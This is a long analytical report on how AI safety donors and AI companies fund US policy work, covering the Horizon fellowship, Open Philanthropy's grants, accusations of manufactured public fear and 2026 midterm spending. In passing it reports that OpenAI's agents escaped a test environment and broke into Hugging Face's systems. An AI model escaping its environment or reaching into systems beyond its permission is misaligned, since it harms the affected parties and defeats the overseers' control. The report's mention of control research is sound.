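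The investment is much weaker evidence about what Anthropic wants from Washington today. Dario Amodei has said that he kept Bankman-Fried off the board and that Bankman-Fried's shares were non-voting. The purchase also counts against the idea that Bankman-Fried was paying to hold AI back, because he put about three times as much into this one AI developer as the Future Fund gave to all its causes combined.

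FTX no longer owns any of Anthropic. In March 2024 the bankruptcy estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its shares for $884 million, and it sold the rest later that year for about $452 million. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors.

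## AI policy staff paid for by AI safety funders

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* began a series by Brendan Bordelon on Open Philanthropy's influence over American policy. He found that Open Philanthropy, through a new nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service, paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics saw a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards rules that suited the largest AI companies.

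### From application to office

Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship in 2021 and paid for the first cohort in 2022. Horizon's founders ran it as consultants until they had set up their own organisation, which now chooses the fellows. People who applied in the summer of 2026 go through four stages, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for students:

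1. Applicants answer written questions. Horizon interviews them, checks their references and pays them to do a short work test.
2. From January to March 2027 the successful applicants train part-time, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write policy memos.
3. In April and May they decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and the offices decide whom to accept.
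4. Most start work in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host office directs and supervises their work.

Horizon fellows earn $130,000 a year, and a new class of senior fellows will earn at least $190,000. Junior fellows earn $78,000 and may work only at think tanks. Appointments last six or twelve months, and fellows can renew them once. By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, and it reported that over 90% of alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. Its past hosts include the State and Commerce departments, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on competition with China.

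According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in the federal government or on Capitol Hill. The House and Senate have ethics rules for fellows paid by outside groups, and neither Politico nor later reporters found that a Horizon fellow had broken them. Horizon's board members sign a conflict-of-interest policy every year, and Horizon says it applies such policies when it selects fellows.

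Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted a much stricter rule. He told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. That would keep Horizon's fellows away from AI and biosecurity, the subjects they know. It would also restrict fellows sponsored by scientific societies, because those societies have opinions about science policy.

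### Horizon's donors

Open Philanthropy published the amount of its grant for the 2022 cohort, $2,869,940, and the names and hosts of all 15 fellows. Ten worked at think tanks, three in federal departments and agencies, and only two in Congress. The grant averaged about $191,000 per fellow, but it also covered payments to some of the hosts and the cost of running the programme.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy, but the organisation's 2022 tax return gives a good idea of the share at the start. Horizon's revenue that year was $11.9 million, according to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page built from federal filings. The return omits donors' names, but its calculation of support from large donors implies that one donor gave about $11.8 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of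 Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave Horizon the same amount, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Examiner dates the gift to 2023, but Horizon's entire revenue that year was only $4.4 million. The 2022 donation was therefore very likely theirs, which would mean that the couple provided almost all of Horizon's early money.

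By 2024 it was harder to tell who was funding Horizon, which took in $13.1 million that year. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from funders' tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable and $300,000 from the Daffy Charitable Fund. All three sponsor donor-advised funds, so the original donors do not appear in public records. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, which may be true, but outsiders cannot check it from these filings.

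David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". This criticism was weak for the first cohort, whose names Open Philanthropy had published on its website, but it applies much better to the money Horizon received in 2024.

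Horizon has some protection against donor pressure. It ended 2024 with $20 million in assets, nearly four times its spending that year, so it could keep operating for some time if a large donor left.

### Why Congress borrows its experts

In 1974 Congress set up its own body of technology experts, the nonpartisan Office of Technology Assessment, which studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Republicans under House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. Max Moran argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) that legislators then had to rely much more on the industries they were supposed to regulate. He reports that six of the largest technology companies now employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

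Congress also finds it hard to hire specialists. The government hires slowly and pays far less than technology companies, and fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices would ideally have permanent experts, partly "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying", and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

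Horizon's arrangement has precedents. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation pays for health policy fellows. TechCongress, a nonprofit that sends technologists to Capitol Hill, placed 15 people in 2026, its 16th cohort, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, mentioned AAAS and TechCongress in their defence. Horizon has given $150,000 to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

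The precedents show that outside pay is normal in Congress, but the early fellowship selected people differently. Its organisers answered applicants' questions online under the name Technology Policy Fellowship. They wrote that they were "particularly excited" about people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity, and said this distinguished the fellowship from AAAS and TechCongress. The application form included a question about how the candidate's interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

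Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. That may well be true of the cohorts Horizon chose itself, but the organisers had picked the first cohort partly for its shared priorities. One member of that cohort joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a leading Democrat on AI. Politico also found a recruitment document from August 2022 that welcomed candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. Preferring people who care about a subject is milder than testing what they believe about it, but may have a similar effect on who applies.

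### What Politico reported

In the autumn of 2023, as the Senate considered how to regulate AI, its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on help from Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of these three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Photographs from a closed Senate meeting with technology executives that September showed at least two Horizon fellows in the room.

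Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the research that such staff read. It gave $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank where Helen Toner worked, before the center opened in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. It gave the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that has long done government work, $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on advanced AI and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. He had been CSET's founding director and had worked in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner, he had also sat on Horizon's advisory board at some point. Two of Horizon's senior people had come from CSET.

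The most awkward document in Bordelon's article was an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher. Alstott sent a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers to several people in a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said that Alstott wanted privacy because the draft was unfinished, and that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. It is reasonable to keep an unfinished draft private, but Alstott was already using this one to persuade congressional staff.

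Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the network would distract Congress from harm that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also warned that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden administration's principles for AI, thought Congress would probably act on AI only once before losing interest. If he was right, attention to distant risks would come at the expense of present ones.

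Bordelon also wrote, without giving names or figures, that researchers with ties to effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The British government had set up its own taskforce on advanced AI that year and recruited researchers to it, so the accusation in Britain mainly concerned whom ministers hired rather than who paid the salaries.

### The replies

Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, even when it paid for the programme directly. He added that it funded many people who did not share its concern about catastrophic risks. Zwetsloot said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies and Horizon did not direct anyone to a particular office. CSET's spokeswoman said its researchers chose their own projects and recommendations.

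The host offices mostly said their fellows had little independent power. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement" in AI policy, while the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on an existing law about computer chips and scientific research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. But Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a page for applicants, had listed "drafting legislation" among the work congressional fellows would do.

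Effective altruists disagreed about the article. Some accused Politico of bad faith and complained that it quoted critics who dismissed AI risk as science fiction but didn't explain the arguments for taking it seriously. Others thought it was fair to raise the investments, board seats and marriage that connected Open Philanthropy with AI companies. One guessed, with 70% confidence, that the risks would look ordinary compared with those of other partnerships between companies, foundations and Congress, and asked for evidence either way.

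### What the fellows changed

Two years later the Washington Examiner, a conservative paper, looked for effects on policy. It focused on export controls that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls", and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both fellows were offered jobs that would keep them in government.

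The Examiner's main example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. During the fellowship, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

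That is suggestive, but an office that already wanted tougher rules on chips might well have picked a fellow who knew about them. The Examiner itself notes that national security hawks support export controls too. Nobody has published drafts or emails showing what the fellow contributed.

Fellows' opinions also varied, according to a source close to Horizon who had socialised with them. Some were sceptical of effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation or against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It is therefore unlikely that the fellows all followed one common position, though they may still have shared priorities. A better test would compare each fellow's views with the position the host held before the fellow arrived, but none of the reporters attempted this.

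Critics have shown that Open Philanthropy helped place people in policy jobs and that a few of them worked on policies effective altruists like, but not that any legislator would have decided differently without them, as the usual standard for capture requires. Unlike the judges the Federalist Society helped supply, fellows have temporary jobs and a boss who can ignore their advice.

The evidence of influence is better for RAND. According to the Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action that the White House was about to announce. Matheny was well placed to know, but RAND, like Atlas, has reason to advertise its influence, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying the main idea to checking a few numbers.

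### Whether the funder stood to gain

Stretton put the accusation most bluntly, in words that both Politico and the Examiner printed: "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress". Politico added the word "industry", which makes the quotation clearer but less accurate, because the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor had made his fortune at Facebook. The foundation did have connections with the AI companies, some of them financial.

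| Connection in 2023 | Did it give Open Philanthropy or its donors a financial interest? |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, in a round that raised $124 million | Yes, although he promised to give any returns to his philanthropic work |
| Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board | No, according to Levine |
| Holden Karnofsky, its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president | Through his family |
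| Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | No, since it was a grant and bought no shares |
| Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016 | Not in OpenAI, though it gave the two men a business relationship |

Toner, one of Horizon's three board members in 2022, was also a director of OpenAI at the time. Horizon did not pay her, and her later vote to dismiss Altman is hard to reconcile with the idea that she was there to protect his company's profits. Still, a senator who took on a Horizon fellow to work on AI rules would have wanted to know that she held both positions.

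Moskovitz's promise removes most of the personal motive. He told Politico that he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to promote safety. Even the whole 2021 round was less than 1% of his fortune, which Politico estimated at nearly $19 billion. But his foundation would have more to spend if Anthropic did well, and he plainly wanted the company to succeed. He therefore had a conflict of interest, in the ordinary sense, in rules that affected Anthropic. Levine was wrong to treat sincere motives as an answer to it, because conflict rules exist for situations where outsiders cannot inspect motives.

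It is less certain whether licensing would have benefited the company. Levine argued that rules aimed only at the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought that the leading companies would find the rules easiest to meet. Both effects are possible. A start-up with a modest model would need no licence, but having to get one would be another obstacle if it later tried to catch up with the leaders.

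The companies also disagreed with each other about licensing. Altman had asked Congress for it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Clark was therefore publicly opposing a policy that was supposed to enrich Anthropic, in which Moskovitz held shares. Congress has not passed a licensing law.

### The story in The New American

Politico greatly overstated its findings in a headline claiming that the network "took over Washington". There were just over a dozen fellows, several of them outside government, in a city with thousands of congressional staff. Politico was more careful in the article itself and gave the people it accused plenty of space to reply.

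The New American, the John Birch Society's magazine, retold the story soon afterwards with most of that care removed.

| Subject | Politico | The New American |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | $5.2 million | $5.2 billion |
| How fellows reached their offices | Horizon denied directing them | Someone had "strategically placed" them |
| Licensing | Raji worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help entrench large companies | Raji contended that Open Philanthropy wanted licensing because it would entrench companies in its network |
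| The 2023 letter on extinction from AI | Some individuals at AI companies signed it | OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it |
| Explanation | A long-standing concern about catastrophic risk, which might also benefit AI companies | A tactic from the "authoritarian playbook" |

The $5.2 billion figure must be a mistake, since Open Philanthropy has directed only about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014. The magazine's change to Raji's argument matters more. She had described a possible effect of licensing, which the magazine presented as the funder's purpose. Rose Martin made the same kind of inference in *Fabian Freeway*. The magazine also kept part of Levine's reply but left out those of Zwetsloot, RAND, Moskovitz and the senators' offices.

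The Examiner's report is much closer to Politico's. The Examiner did its own reporting on export controls and quoted evidence that the fellows disagreed with one another. But it reused Stretton's quotation and Horizon's reply from 2023 without dating them, so readers could easily mistake an old exchange for new criticism.

### Coefficient Giving and the AI companies' money

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said the new name marked its growth from managing one couple's giving to advising many donors, with "coefficient" suggesting a multiplier. The organisation still publishes its earlier pages with a note about the change, which suggests it isn't trying to hide its past. Suspicious readers may still see the same motive as in the Koch network's renaming, which followed years of criticism. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that the name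 "effective altruism" carries "a lot of baggage", according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, but Open Philanthropy's old name didn't include those words.

Berger expects Coefficient to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. That makes Coefficient far larger than the network Bordelon described, though most of its giving is unrelated to AI. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told the news site Semafor in September.

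The question he was answering will become more pressing. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, their founders and employees will have enormous sums to donate. Berger estimated that AI wealth would likely add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, depending on the companies' value. Much of the money for AI policy work could then come from people who own shares in the companies that the policies would bind. Their financial interest would be more obvious than the one critics alleged in 2023, when the evidence was one investor's stake and a marriage.

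For now, Coefficient's money sometimes pays for scrutiny that the companies may not welcome. In November 2025 it gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood's chief scientist as one of the outside investigators. TNW points out that a fall in AI share prices could shrink the budget for such work when the public most needed it.

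### A first AI hire in the House

In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised for a fellow to work only on AI in his personal office from the start of the next Congress. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found no other House member who had directly recruited someone for such a job. In other offices, the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects. Moran told Irwin that he wanted the fellow in addition to his legislative staff.

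He had already introduced a bill to make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and had co-sponsored another to make them keep the ability to shut down their models. Because he recruits the fellow himself, voters will know who this adviser answers to.

It is only one post, however. Committee staff hold most of the technical knowledge in Congress, and the majority party hires most of them. Horizon plans to place its first senior fellows in 2027, in roles that include advising top decision-makers.

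## The claim that donors manufactured public fear of AI

Horizon's critics worried about advisers in a few dozen offices, but a larger accusation is that the same donors frightened the whole American public. In this account, rich effective altruists paid hundreds of groups to warn that AI could destroy humanity, reporters repeated the warnings, and people who might have welcomed the technology turned against it. The claim that donors manufactured public opinion depends on whether the warnings they funded reached the public, whether they hid their role, and whether people would feel differently about AI without that funding.

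### Sacks's two accusations

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, first targeted a company. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). He meant that Anthropic was scaring officials into passing rules that would stifle start-ups. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" using its influence in California to set rules for the whole country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that people were making "inaccurate claims" about its policies. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had invested in it.

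In November Sacks said the donors paid for a "Doomer Industrial Complex." He relied on a map of the field by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had listed hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

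Weiss-Blatt concluded that the groups were top-down and "not a grassroots movement." Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that her map shows hundreds of separate organizations using similar language, which is not the same as coordination. He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the dangers that interest the billionaire donors.

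Sacks kept up the attack in 2026, saying that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. In August that year, Amodei denied that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom but admitted that AI had a problem with trust (Ma, 2026).

### How the total passes $1 billion

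In *2023*, an article published that year on the technology news site Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars since 2014, using effective altruist organisations' own websites and public databases of grants. Another summary of the same kind of data reached $883 million. In a post copied on a bookmarking page, *Test Information Space*, she wrote that neither figure included the $665 million of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, and that adding it brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

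The total passes $1 billion only because of one organisation. Nearly all of its $665 million came from a gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made in 2021, and the figure measures what the institute received, not what it spent. Any money still in its endowment has not been used to make the public afraid of AI. Adding the institute's receipts to a list of grants could also count some money twice, if the institute passed it on to another group on the map.

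Even the half billion is roughly $50 million a year, spread over hundreds of recipients. The Koch network planned to spend $889 million in one two-year election cycle. Weiss-Blatt could make her calculations from public sources because many of the donors had published their grants, which makes it hard to accuse those donors of secrecy.

The total also combines different kinds of work. The map includes both university laboratories and campaign groups, and Open Philanthropy paid for technical research and for think-tank papers aimed at officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Safety groups changed strategy when they turned to social media videos.

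Those videos are Sacks's best evidence, because someone funded them to change public opinion. ControlAI, a campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid a YouTube creator to make in 2025 drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

Much larger totals also circulate. A New York Post article, excerpted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, reported that a group called the Bull Moose Project claimed "doomers" had spent $5.9 billion, including more than $611 million in political donations. The political figure is nearly 14 times what all the safety-side super PACs combined spent in the 2026 midterms, so most of it must be ordinary political giving by people who also fund AI safety. The article mainly quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American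 AI, a group funded by the AI industry's largest super PAC.

### September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under control.

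Coxon's post had over 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Ten days later it had more than 170 million, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model had 136 million views. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down.

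Trump responded on 14 September with a burst of posts. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy, and grouped them with climate change and the Russia investigation. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported him. The Defense Department posted its slogan against effective altruism, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

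Trump and Sacks explained the alarm in incompatible ways. Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks's answer is that the rules would protect the biggest companies from competition, a common motive in business. But if Trump is right that regulation would ruin the companies, their leaders have little reason to invent the danger.

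Coxon does not fit Sacks's theory well either. He attacked the company that was supposed to profit from the fear, weeks before it planned to sell shares to the public. Conservatives found his sudden fame suspicious, and The Daily Wire called him a "random guy" who had appeared "out of nowhere". Some people thought Hubinger's reply was clever marketing. Axios pointed out that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Musk had been giving similar odds of disaster for years, so marketing isn't needed to explain what Hubinger said.

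On 18 September the blogger Kevin Bass posted a long analysis of Anthropic's money, which drew nearly six million views within a day. He argued that one circle of people creates alarm about AI and then receives the budgets and authority for dealing with it. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a similar loop, in which AI companies commission safety tests, the testers publicise alarming results, philanthropists subsidise the journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the testers more power.

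Parts of this loop exist, and a tester whose income depends on alarm has a reason to exaggerate. But the same could be true of any safety inspector, and the loop is a scandal only if the results are wrong. OpenAI disclosed the most alarming event of the summer, the escape of its agents into Hugging Face's systems in July, even though doing so did not serve its commercial interest.

### Two links in the *Stanford Review*

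Wang (2026) cited documents to accuse effective altruists of a coordinated, "premeditated effort" to win support for a government slowdown of AI. The article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. One of its main examples is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter and said so openly. Wang tried to connect Guidelight's two leaders to effective altruist money.

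Page Hedley, one of the leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Wang's evidence is Hedley's LinkedIn profile and an archived page from the fund's website. These support the link between Hedley's employer and Bankman-Fried, but they do not show any of the fund's money reaching Hedley, Guidelight or the letter. The fund collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley took the job and more than three years before the letter.

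The federal record shows that the other leader, Steven Adler, gave money on 22 April 2026 to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC that supports AI regulation. Wang adds that the super PAC gets most of its money from Public First Action, a nonprofit that Anthropic largely funds. But Adler gave money to the super PAC rather than receiving it, so his gift is good evidence of what he believes, not that Anthropic directs him.

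Both links are real, but links like these turn up whether or not anyone is coordinating. Sacks himself edited the *Stanford Review* as a student, but that doesn't show he had anything to do with Wang's article.

### Reporters, subpoenas and shared funders

In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) accused organisations that warn about AI of falsely presenting themselves as independent. In journalism, the charge centres on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds fellowships for reporters in established newsrooms. Its funders have included Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. Like Horizon, Tarbell pays its fellows while their hosts supervise them.

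Readers of a fellow's article about AI risk deserve to know about the funding, and a newsroom can easily mention it. A list of fellows and funders can't show whether the funding changes the coverage, but someone could find out by comparing fellows' stories with other reporters' stories on the same subject.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics, so Transformer shares funders with many of the groups it covers. Transformer runs a widely used tracker of AI election money, based on federal filings that anyone can check.

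In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, seeking to learn who funded them and whether Musk was behind them. Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog, both denied that he was and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate them. OpenAI had some reason to question Encode, which had filed a brief on Musk's side, but the Midas Project had taken no part in the case.

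A subpoena can trace money far better than a chart of connections can. But responding to one costs a small organisation a lot in legal fees, and the subpoena may scare donors away, as the state's demand did in the *First Choice* case.

### Critics on the left

Left-wing critics attack the same donors for different reasons. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once defended effective altruism, now calls it "a dangerous cult". Torres (2026) warns in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic's sale of shares will send billions of dollars to the movement. Much of the evidence concerns hypocrisy. The umbrella organisation Effective Ventures bought a mansion in Oxfordshire, and William MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote a book while he talked about giving away half his income. These are fair criticisms of how the movement spends money, but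 they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that a movement meant to help distant strangers now pays mostly its own members. It portrays the donors as talking to each other, whereas Sacks describes them as aggressive propagandists.

Other critics on the left make accusations much closer to Sacks's. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify limits on their smaller rivals. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch compares the companies' leaders with those of the tobacco industry. It raises the possibility that the leaders agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, but says they more likely noticed how well the story worked and "pushed ahead", which is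 a charge of opportunism rather than conspiracy. These critics want stricter rules on the harm AI does now, whereas Sacks wants as few rules as possible.

People inside the field also have doubts about the money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI", meaning much of their wealth would disappear if the industry crashed. That would be a conflict of interest, but it would give them a reason to calm public fear of AI.

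### Money in the midterms

Both sides of the argument spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants one federal law to override state AI rules, started in August 2025. It had more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Public First, a rival network that favours tighter regulation, followed a few months later.

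| Group | Main known donors | Donors it keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, a super PAC | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million each | None |
| Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) | Leading the Future | Any others |
| Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) | Anthropic, $20 million | All others |
| Public First's three super PACs | Amodei, $1 million; Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher, $500,000 | Whoever gave the money that came through Public First Action |

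The safety side was less open about its election money than the other side was. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* called it "ironic" that Public First Action lists transparency as its top issue. Anthropic had forbidden the group to use the $20 million to influence federal elections. Yet by spring 2026 the group had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors, whom it refused to name. At the time, no other AI group was sending money to super PACs through a 501(c)(4).

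Anthropic's condition also achieves less than it seems, because its money can free up the anonymous gifts to be spent on elections. Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and he is right, but the people who run it are asking AI companies to be more open than the law requires.

The AI industry also distances itself from political donations. Brockman says he gives in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI claim to be staying out of the midterms. As a government contractor, the AI company Perplexity cannot legally spend on elections, but it gave $100,000 through a separate company. Transformer, which shares funders with the safety groups, reported all this, so the shared funding did not stop it from criticising its own side.

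*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) give totals as of different dates.

| Date | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | Spending by the Leading the Future and Public First networks | $50.7 million |
| Mid-October | Spending by safety groups and individual donors | $48 million |
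| 6 November | Spending by pro-industry super PACs | $27.9 million |
| 6 November | Spending by super PACs that favour regulation | $44.4 million |

The October figure is higher than the later one because it includes individuals' donations as well as super PAC spending. More than two-fifths of the primary money, $21.3 million, was spent on one candidate for Congress in New York, Alex Bores. Afterwards the industry largely withdrew, and the networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The safety side can therefore no longer claim to be hopelessly outspent.

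Both sides also paid to influence opinion online. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention a sponsor, but one named Build American AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders are behind much of the outcry against safety groups, but accepts that those groups are also well funded. The Midas Project, which OpenAI subpoenaed, runs Model Republic, so Model Republic is not a neutral source. If its evidence about the payments is sound, the influencers' paid promotion is closer to astroturfing than anything Sacks has described, because the sponsors mostly stayed hidden.

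### Testing the claim against the polls

If donors created the public fear of AI, it should have grown when they began to address the public. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in late 2022 and 52% in August 2023, and it was still about half in 2025. The jump in 2023 came just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but also just after that spring's open letters, in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause and hundreds of experts warned of extinction, so donors may be partly responsible. ControlAI's paid videos, however, appeared two years later, when the figure had already stopped rising.

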